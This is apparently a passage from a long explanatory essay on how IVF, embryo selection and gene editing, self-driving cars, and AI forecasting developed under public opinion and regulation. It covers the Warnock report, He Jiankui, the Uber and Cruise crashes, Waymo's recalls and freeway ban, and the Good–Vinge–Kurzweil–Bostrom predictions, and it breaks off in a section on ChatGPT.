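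Support then grew as more people knew a family that had used IVF. In Australia, approval of IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. In the United States, Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* found in May 2024 that 82% considered IVF morally acceptable. Only 49% considered it morally acceptable to destroy frozen embryos left over from IVF, and 43% disagreed. Clinics often create more embryos than a couple will use, so many people approve of the treatment but object to one of its usual consequences.

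*Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) reports the first attempt to count IVF births worldwide by a consistent method. Researchers estimated that 10–13 million babies were born through IVF between 1978 and 2018, using international registry data and extrapolating where countries had reported nothing. Preliminary figures bring the total to 13–17 million by 2024. In Australia, about one baby in 16 is now conceived through IVF.

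### The Warnock report and the 14-day limit

In 1982 the British government appointed a committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to decide what the law should allow. Its 1984 report accepted IVF as a treatment, proposed a public authority to license clinics and research, and recommended making it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

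The committee chose 14 days because at about day 15 a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks out the head-to-tail axis of the body. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so one can argue that it is not yet a single individual. It also has no nervous system and cannot feel pain. But the committee admitted that development is continuous and that no stage is more important than another. It wanted a precise limit partly "in order to allay public anxiety", and a limit in days is easy to check.

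The report met opposition. Three of the committee's own members opposed all embryo research, and in 1985 a bill to ban it won a preliminary vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66. The bill failed only because Parliament ran out of time. Supporters of research used the delay to campaign. In April 1990, shortly before the decisive vote, a London team announced the first pregnancies after genetic testing of embryos, which showed members of Parliament that research could also help families with inherited diseases. The Commons then voted by 364 to 193 to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began licensing clinics and laboratories in 1991.

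The 14-day limit barely restricted research for its first 25 years, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Pressure to extend the limit followed. The International Society for Stem Cell Research removed culture beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work in 2021, and the HFEA proposed a 28-day limit in 2024. According to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026), 14 days was still the usual limit in most countries in July 2026.

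### The American combination of no funding and light regulation

The US government withheld money for IVF research but left private clinics mostly alone. By 1975 it had stopped new federal grants for the research until an Ethics Advisory Board could review the subject. Experiments virtually ceased, according to Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research*. In 1979 the board found such research ethically acceptable in principle, but the government let the board lapse the next year without lifting the requirement for its approval. The National Institutes of Health therefore still could not fund IVF research a decade later, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. Congress abolished the requirement in 1993, but since 1996 it has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos.

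None of this stopped treatment. *Assisted Reproductive Technology Surveillance* (Sunderam, Kissin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first American IVF baby was born in 1981 and that the number of clinics and procedures has increased steadily since. Patients paid for IVF themselves or through insurance. By refusing to fund the research, the government gave up the influence that comes with grants, such as ethical review and a say in which experiments come first.

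Both countries divided the imagined endpoint into parts and treated each part differently.

| Part of the endpoint | United Kingdom | United States (federal rules) |
|---|---|---|
| IVF for infertility | Licensed clinics | Legal; clinics report success rates but need no federal licence |
| Embryo research | Up to 14 days, under licence | No federal money; no time limit on private research |
| Testing for serious inherited disease | For conditions the HFEA has approved | Clinics and patients decide |
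| Choosing embryos for height or intelligence | Illegal | No federal ban |
| Pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo | Illegal | Regulators may not consider applications |

### Whether the British law is a model for AI

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, presents the British approach as an example for AI in her book *AI Needs You* (2024). She attributes its success to the "careful setting of boundaries and pursuit of consensus" and to the leadership of Warnock and Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister at the time. She likens today's worries about AI to the biotechnology debates of the 1970s and 1980s, when people also feared corporate influence and an unknown future.

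In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of her book and two others, Chesterman (2025) thinks she exaggerates. He argues that fertility treatment has an unusually clear goal, which made it easier for people to debate and draw the red lines beyond it. He also considers reproduction an odd example of consensus, since reproductive rights have become one of the most divisive issues in American politics.

The history supports Chesterman on the limits of the comparison. British legislators could regulate a physical object that existed in a few laboratories and whose age they could measure in days. They also set the limit well beyond what scientists could then do, so nobody had to give up profitable work. AI has no such obvious marker, and the companies that make it already earn a lot from it. But the method of licensing an accepted use while forbidding others does carry over, and it let British clinics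 grow without a decision on Huxley's whole vision.

### From testing for one disease to ranking embryos

IVF produces several embryos, which makes it possible to choose between them. An embryologist grows each embryo for five or six days, removes a few cells from the outer layer that will form the placenta, and freezes the embryo while a laboratory examines the DNA. The clinic then transfers an embryo without the harmful mutation. If one parent carries a single copy of the mutation for Huntington's disease, each embryo has a one in two chance of inheriting it. If both parents carry a mutation for cystic fibrosis, on average one embryo in four will have the disease.

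In 1990, the London team could not yet do this for most diseases. It determined only the sex of the embryos and transferred female ones, because the disorders it wanted to avoid mainly affect boys. Tests for particular mutations followed within a few years.

Height, intelligence and the risk of heart disease do not depend on one gene. Thousands of variants each have a tiny effect, and researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people. They add them up in a polygenic score:

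score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

where x is the number of copies of a variant that a person has (0, 1 or 2) and w is its estimated effect. A company can calculate the same score for an embryo and rank it against the others.

How much parents gain by taking the top-ranked embryo depends on how well the score predicts the trait and on how much the embryos differ. The average gain over a randomly chosen embryo is about

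gain = m × σ × √(R²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait in the population (15 points for IQ), and R² is the share of the trait's variation that the score accounts for. The formula divides by two because embryos with the same parents differ less than strangers do. The factor m is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws lies above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

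In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by an average of 11.5 points. They optimistically assumed that researchers would one day know all the simple additive genetic effects on intelligence, equivalent to an R² of 50%. Genetic scores available a few years later had an R² of about 5%, which would give a much smaller gain.

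| Number of embryos | Average gain if R² = 5% | Average gain if R² = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 IQ points | 4.2 IQ points |
| 5 | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 18.8 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. With the weaker score, going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only 2.3 points, whereas a better score raises the gain for any number of embryos. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated that parents using the scores of the time would gain about 2.5 IQ points, or 2.5 centimetres of height.

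Individual children vary widely around these averages. Karavani and colleagues also looked at large families with adult children, and in most of them the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest. Scores tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, because they partly reflect the homes in which people grew up. They also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original research participants, who were mostly European.

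Biology also limits the choice. According to Lyne, a woman has about a 30% chance of a live birth from each IVF cycle she starts at 35, and about a 15% chance at 40. Many patients have only one or two healthy embryos, and the top-ranked one may fail to produce a pregnancy.

For diseases, companies can make a small benefit sound large. If a condition affects one person in 100 and selection halves the risk, the child's chance of avoiding it rises from 99% to 99.5%. About 200 couples would have to select embryos this way to prevent one case. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy* (2026) reports that American companies sell such tests and that some also screen for IQ and height. Children made to specification have therefore arrived in a weak form, since parents can choose only among embryos that combine their own genes by chance.

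### He Jiankui's experiment and the calls for a moratorium

Gene editing would remove that restriction. The CRISPR-Cas9 method cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell's repair of the cut can disable or alter a gene. Changes made to an embryo are heritable, meaning that a child born from it can pass them on.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene *CCR5*, which HIV normally needs to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent a father from infecting his child by washing the sperm, so the twins did not need the edit to be born without HIV. The technique was also dangerous. Hunt reports that in several studies, cutting both strands of DNA in embryos caused large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome.

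Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including two of CRISPR's pioneers, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They proposed that no country allow it for a fixed period. Each country could then decide for itself, but only after public notice and debate.

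He Jiankui announced two reportedly healthy babies with parents who wanted them, and similar news had helped IVF gain acceptance in 1978. But he had no patient whom only the new method could help. Scientists had also publicly agreed that nobody should attempt it yet, whereas Edwards and Steptoe had broken no such agreement. A healthy newborn would also be weaker evidence that editing is safe than Louise Brown was for IVF, because an unintended mutation might cause harm only decades later or in the next generation.

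In May 2025 three international organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable gene editing. Their members edit the cells of existing patients, whose children do not inherit the changes. They had an interest in distancing this work from embryo editing, as nanotechnology researchers had in distancing theirs from assemblers. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told NPR that a mistake by a company in a hurry could set back the whole field.

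### The companies of 2025 and 2026, and whether the line has held

The technical objection has weakened since 2018. Base editing, a newer form of CRISPR, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Doctors used it in 2025 to treat a baby with a rare and dangerous metabolic disease. In 2026 two research teams reported using it on human embryos in the laboratory with unprecedented precision. Amander Clark of UCLA, who was not involved, told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought editing embryos was a non-starter. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that the prospect has long alarmed bioethicists and that scientists say significant obstacles remain.

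Several American start-ups want to take the technique further. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York. Origin is testing its editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos that carry disease mutations. Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Tie told NPR that she hopes to gather enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the ban.

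Tie says she wants only to prevent disease. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, does not believe the companies are being honest and thinks their real business is improving babies. Some supporters are open about wanting this. In June 2025, about 100 people met in Berkeley to discuss reproductive technology, and Undark reported clear interest there in engineering smarter and stronger children as well as healthier ones.

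Most couples at risk of passing on an inherited disease can already use embryo testing, which narrows the medical case for editing. If each embryo has a one in two chance of carrying a mutation, the chance that all three embryos carry it is one in eight. The cases where testing cannot help, such as when both parents have cystic fibrosis, are rare. The stronger argument for editing is that it could help couples who produce very few embryos. One couple who donated embryos to Origin and invested in it have a family history of an inherited bowel cancer. After several rounds of IVF, they obtained one embryo without the mutation, and lost the pregnancy.

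Bans on heritable editing have held so far. About 70 countries prohibit it, according to Hunt, and nobody is publicly known to have produced another edited child since He's experiment. Public opinion gave legislators little reason to relax the rules. In a 2016 American poll, most respondents opposed changing the genes of unborn babies, even to prevent serious inherited diseases (Begley 2016, *STAT-Harvard poll*). Opposition was strongest to edits meant to raise intelligence or improve looks.

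Other limits have loosened gradually. Embryo testing began with diseases that kill children, and some American clinics now offer it for height. In 2015 the British Parliament allowed mitochondrial donation, which replaces the small amount of DNA outside an egg's or embryo's nucleus with a donor's. Daughters can pass that DNA on, but the government did not class the treatment as genetic modification. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight babies in July 2025. In each case supporters could point to particular families who would benefit, and IVF had already made the clinics, frozen embryos and laboratory skills common.

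The same steps have also reduced the demand for what Haldane and Huxley imagined. IVF lets most infertile couples have a child without an artificial womb, and testing lets most couples with a known mutation have a healthy child without editing. All of the 13–17 million children born through IVF by 2024 grew in a woman's uterus, and very few of their parents were trying to enhance their children's traits.

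## Self-driving cars and the accidents that slowed them

In the 2010s many car makers and technology companies expected to sell cars that would take their owners anywhere without a driver. Researchers had pursued this goal for decades. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts that in 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. Around 2016 companies began to promise dates. In August 2016 Ford announced a car without a steering wheel or pedals for 2021, which it planned to use first in a taxi service. That October Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

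Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, tracks twenty predictions that senior executives made around that time. He reports that none of the eighteen due by the end of 2025 had come true. He chose the list himself and judges it strictly. He does not count a taxi as self-driving if it relies on remote staff for help, so someone with a looser definition might call a few of the predictions late instead of wrong.

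### Brooks's own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions with dates attached, and he has scored them in public every New Year since. He expected companies to start with driverless taxis that ran only in certain cities or neighbourhoods, and perhaps only at certain hours and in good weather. He rejected the popular idea that driverless cars would replace ordinary cars one for one.

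| Brooks's prediction | Not before | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed pick-up points | 2022 (2021 in the latest scorecard) | Brooks does not count the San Francisco service of 2023, because remote staff helped the cars |
| Driverless taxis over wider areas in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo ran in 5 cities at the end of 2025 and in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026 |
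| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo would have to more than triple its cities in 2027 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within a limited area | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |

Most of these are "no earlier than" dates, which are easier to get right than the executives' deadlines, because a technology that never arrives cannot prove them wrong. Brooks's clearest miss was the taxi with free choice of destination; by his own account, a service that looked and felt like one arrived eight years before his date. He did not count this as a plain error, because the cars had human help and were less flexible than an ordinary taxi about where they stopped. Passengers would probably judge the forecast more harshly. In January 2026 he thought Tesla was years away from realistically using a taxi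 without a steering wheel. Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin later that year, and federal regulators opened an investigation the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Brooks was more accurate about the form the technology would take, since driverless cars did arrive as taxis confined to particular areas. But he also expected cities to keep human drivers out of some of those areas, which has not happened. Robotaxis share the streets with everyone else, which is why so many of their mistakes involve police officers, construction crews and school buses.

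### Driver assistance and robotaxis

Engineers describe automation in cars on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person has to watch the road all the time. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, and a person has to take over when the car signals. A level 4 car never needs a person to take over within a set area and set conditions. Level 5 removes those limits. The car people expected to own was at or near level 5, and no company claims to have built one.

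Two intermediate stages developed instead. Private buyers got driver assistance, mostly at level 2, which Tesla sold under the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Brooks writes that many buyers paid for the software because they expected their cars to earn money as driverless taxis. The taxi companies came much closer to level 4, because they can choose their streets, map them in detail and keep cars off the road in bad weather. They can also spread the cost of expensive sensors over many rides a day. A private owner wants to drive to places that nobody has mapped, and has no depot or support staff.

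Robotaxis depend on remote support staff. When a Waymo car cannot determine how to proceed, a person in a control centre looks at its camera images and gives it instructions, without steering it directly. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from the staff. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the staff could not keep up with the requests. Waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service.

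Outsiders have disagreed about how often the cars need help. Brooks reports a common belief that they need it every few miles, but Waymo's filings with California suggest it is much rarer. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles. This figure and the one Brooks reports may not measure the same thing, since a car could get advice without stopping. The frequency of help matters because each person the company has to employ elsewhere reduces the savings from removing the driver.

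Driver assistance and robotaxis also came under different rules. An owner who uses driver assistance is still the driver, so after a crash much of the argument is about whether that person was paying attention. Manufacturers can sell these cars without asking each state for permission to operate them. A robotaxi has no driver to blame, and the company that runs it needs permits. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Most people also encounter robotaxis without choosing to, as pedestrians, cyclists or firefighters trying to get past. Robotaxis therefore drew closer supervision, although cars with driver assistance are far more common.

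### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, was running Uber's experimental driving software, with an operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and set out its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

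The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, according to a summary of the findings in Bus & Motorcoach News. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber had not programmed the software to allow for that. Smart Cities Dive reports that the software kept changing its classification of her, so it could not predict her path, and that it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. At the speed limit of 45 miles per hour, a car covers about 370 feet in 5.6 seconds and 79 feet in 1.2 seconds. Hard braking from that speed on a dry road takes roughly 100 feet, so the software detected her early enough for the car to stop but recognised the danger too late.

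The operator was watching a video on her phone. Streetsblog USA reports that the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have helped, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems were incompatible. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber's test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, and that it had cut the operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The safety board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor operator supervision and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

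These findings apply to driver assistance too. A person watching a machine that nearly always works will eventually stop paying attention. Uber removed the second operator, who might have noticed this lapse, and put nothing in place to do the same job.

Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. The rest of the industry was less affected. Waymo had begun running cars with nobody in them around Phoenix shortly before the accident, and it opened a driverless taxi service to the public there in 2020. The federal safety board asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require safety assessments from every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads, as NHTSA (2020) recounts in its reply. Musk's deadline had passed eleven weeks before the accident, so the accident cannot explain why he missed it.

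### The Cruise collision and what the company left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless taxi service in the centre of a major American city. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She was critically injured.

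Cruise met regulators and other officials the next day. Its staff meant to play a full video of the accident and let it "speak for itself", according to Cruise's summary of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly, and the staff did not mention the dragging. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete video because it was fixated on blaming the human driver. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise had misled them on purpose.

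The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. The DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the accident and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency, as Luu notes in a summary of the law firm's report. General Motors stopped all of Cruise's operations within weeks, and the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission began inquiries. In December 2024 General Motors closed the taxi business for good.

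The collision alone would probably have harmed Cruise much less. A human driver had caused the first impact, and Cruise could have changed the software that made the car pull over. But the DMV relies on companies to report what their cars do. If it could not trust Cruise's account of such a widely discussed accident, it had little reason to trust the routine crash reports that the permits depended on. Waymo kept its permits after one of its cars struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, although two federal agencies opened investigations. The comparison is rough, because the child's injuries were much less serious and the DMV had also judged Cruise's cars unsafe.

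Losing its permits only partly explains Cruise's closure. When General Motors withdrew, it cited growing competition and the time and money that a taxi business would still need. Waymo had kept expanding during the year Cruise was mostly off the road, so the scandal weakened Cruise's commercial position while General Motors was already covering heavy losses.

### What Waymo's safety figures can show

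Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes that cause any injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A year earlier, the company claimed reductions of 91% and 80%, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

To make the comparison, Waymo estimates how often people crash on similar roads in the same cities and applies that rate to its own mileage. In a detailed version published in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles with no one at the wheel, its researchers found especially large reductions in crashes between vehicles at junctions, where human drivers often misjudge a gap or run a red light. Robotaxi companies must report even minor contact, but people often don't report small collisions, so the researchers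 had to estimate how many human crashes were missing from police records. Underreporting matters less for serious crashes, which people can rarely hide.

Independent checks are more limited but support the same conclusion. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars. Across California, Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, down from about 10.3 per million the quarter before. These figures include any contact at all, so there is no comparable rate for human drivers. Some of the improvement may also come from changes in conditions, such as where the cars drove.

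Critics sometimes use figures that show much less. *California to Waymo* (2026), from the truckers' magazine Land Line, reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 crashes that self-driving vehicles had in California that year. Waymo also ran most of the state's self-driving vehicles, so the count doesn't measure how safely its vehicles drive.

Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. American traffic kills about 1.25 people per 100 million miles. If a company drove n miles without a death, it could be 95% confident that its true death rate was below 3/n per mile. To show that it was safer than the average driver, it would need to drive about 240 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000125) without a death, and any death would raise the figure. At its summer 2026 mileage, Waymo's California fleet would take almost two years to drive that far.

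An average can also hide a flaw in Waymo's software, which, unlike one human driver's carelessness, is present in every car in the fleet. Waymo's worst problems in 2026 were on freeways, but most of its record comes from ordinary streets because it began offering freeway rides only in November 2025.

### Recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo filed five recalls in twelve months. A recall of this kind usually means a software update, and the cars stay in service.

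| Date | Fault | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing school buses that had stopped for children | About 3,000 |
| May 2026 | Driving into standing water on faster roads | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals | 4,488 |

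Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again after the company thought it had fixed the problem, though nobody was hurt in any of the incidents. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes near San Francisco, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo stopped its freeway rides, changed the software and resumed them from late July. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

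The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all Californian freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states. The ban was much narrower than Cruise's penalty. Rules the DMV had adopted in April let it restrict part of a company's operations, so Waymo's cars could continue to carry passengers on other roads.

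### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week. In September, it provided about 357,000 a week in California, 50% more than a year earlier. It also opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa that month. But Hubbard found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, or sent cars to prepare new areas. Either way, the cars wear out and need as much remote help on empty miles as on paid ones.

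Amazon's Zoox is a distant second in the United States, with a limited service in cars without driver's controls. Tesla started its Austin service in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis, and Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit, plans to add 200 driverless lorries by the end of 2026 and wants to have 30,000 on American roads by 2030.

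Workers and cities have opposed these services with limited success. The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, backed Californian bills to require a human operator in heavy self-driving lorries, but the governor vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. The DMV's rules of April 2026 then allowed companies to test and run these lorries without a human operator. An association of independent truckers objects that regulators are relaxing standards for an industry that resists even minimal transparency. Cities in California cannot ban robotaxis because that power belongs to state agencies. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that this frustrates local politicians, including a state senator who accused Waymo of "risking the ultimate tragedy".

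Federal regulators can order investigations and recalls, but the states decide who may operate a service. Even a state that supports self-driving cars can be slow to approve an expansion. California's DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo in November 2025, but the CPUC did not clear it for passengers until 14 August 2026. The approval covers 18 counties, though Waymo does not yet serve all of them.

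### Who learned from the public trials

Jack Stilgoe, a British scholar of science and technology policy, argued in 2018 that society has to learn about self-driving cars while their software learns on public roads. He urged people to ask who is learning, what they learn and how. He worried that companies treat each crash as data for improving their own software, while the public bears part of the risk and learns much less.

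Companies have learned a great deal. Uber told the safety board that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Waymo owns its fleet, so it can send a correction to every car without waiting for owners to act.

Regulators learned more slowly, often from people who had suffered the consequences. San Francisco's emergency services complained for years that robotaxis blocked their vehicles. Under California's 2026 rules, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Police can also cite the company for a traffic violation, which had been difficult when a car had no driver to ticket.

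Residents had little say in the trials. They took part because of where they lived, as the people of Oklahoma City did in the sonic boom tests, but in their case no agency carried out systematic surveys. Companies have also kept some of the most useful information private. Waymo's published data for California do not show how many trips take place in each neighbourhood, so residents cannot compare the number of incidents near them with the amount of driving there.

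The school bus recall shows why outside observers matter. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses, once just after a pupil had crossed in front of the car. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and said its cars now performed better than human drivers in this situation. The district then reported at least five more violations, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under examination had happened after Waymo said the problem was fixed.

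## Artificial intelligence, from imagined superintelligence to chatbots and agents

Artificial intelligence, or AI, is a loose name for computer systems that do work that normally requires human intelligence, such as understanding a sentence or recognising a face. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described its most influential imagined endpoint in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how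 to control it. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

Nobody had built a superintelligence by December 2026. Companies were selling chatbots, which answer people in ordinary language, and agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. These products were useful enough to earn billions of dollars, but they also caused disputes that reached the courts, Congress and local ballots.

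### How the endpoint became a forecast

Vernor Vinge, an American computer scientist and novelist, turned Good's argument into a prediction. In 1983 he wrote that machines would carry humanity past a point he called the Singularity, beyond which nobody could foresee events. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he was surer of this outcome than of the technical process behind it, which he considered unimportant. In a 1993 paper for NASA he named three mechanisms: accelerating technical progress, an intelligence explosion and people's desire for competitive advantage. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

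The inventor Ray Kurzweil added a theory of why progress should keep accelerating. He accepted that any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve. But he argued that a new technology with a steeper curve takes over each time, so overall progress stays exponential. He expected human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) analysed how fast the last stage might go. He used a simple relation:

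rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose ability starts at 1 and recalcitrance stays at 1. If people supply a constant effort of 0.7 a year, ability reaches 8 after ten years. If the machine does the design work itself, and its effort equals 0.7 times its ability, ability doubles about once a year and reaches roughly 1,100 in the same period. As long as people do the design work, progress depends on salaries, chips and electricity, all of which other people can withhold.

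These writers did discuss some intermediate stages. Vinge expected automation to take over more and more skilled jobs on the way. Bostrom wrote that a takeoff lasting decades would give political institutions time to respond, while one lasting days would not. But none of them described in any detail a mediocre but useful general-purpose machine that hundreds of millions of people would talk to every week. Vinge also considered laws against dangerous automation but dismissed them, arguing that because every advance gives its owner an economic or military advantage, a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

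### Believers, sceptics and the shape of the curve

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, call people who expect AI to remake society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Bostrom is a weak transformationalist, because in 2009 he said the outcome depended on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible.

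Sceptics also come in weak and strong forms. Weak sceptics are willing to forecast technology decades ahead but use a different model. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, argues that Kurzweil mistook the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. The two are hard to tell apart early on, because an S-curve far below its ceiling also grows by a nearly constant percentage. Modis's own method has failed too. He estimated from early figures that internet use would level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can make useful forecasts that far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

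Fisher and Severini conclude that the two camps disagree more about how history works than about the machines. They trace the belief in endless acceleration to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 used growth in coal extraction to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. They also argue that weak transformationalists depend on strong ones. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curves and turned to surveys of experts, but many of those experts had probably absorbed the same ideas. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters, and the response rate in one survey was only 31%.

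Strong transformationalists give social feedback no role in their forecasts, because they expect competition to carry the technology past any obstacle. Social feedback matters a great deal to weak transformationalists' forecasts, because lawsuits, protests and shortages of money can affect whether the trends continue, which is Bostrom's first condition. The events of 2026, which came after Fisher and Severini drew this distinction, put those trends under more strain.

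### What the chatbots changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers had used such models for years, but ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser try one for free.

ChatGPT's launch was a focusing event even though no accident had occurred. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) examined 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months, posted by 1.6 million people in 117 countries. People whose jobs involve programming or mathematics tended to join the discussion earlier and be more positive. People who write for a living joined later and were more sceptical. The discussion grew more critical mostly because of these later arrivals, rather than because early enthusiasts changed their minds.

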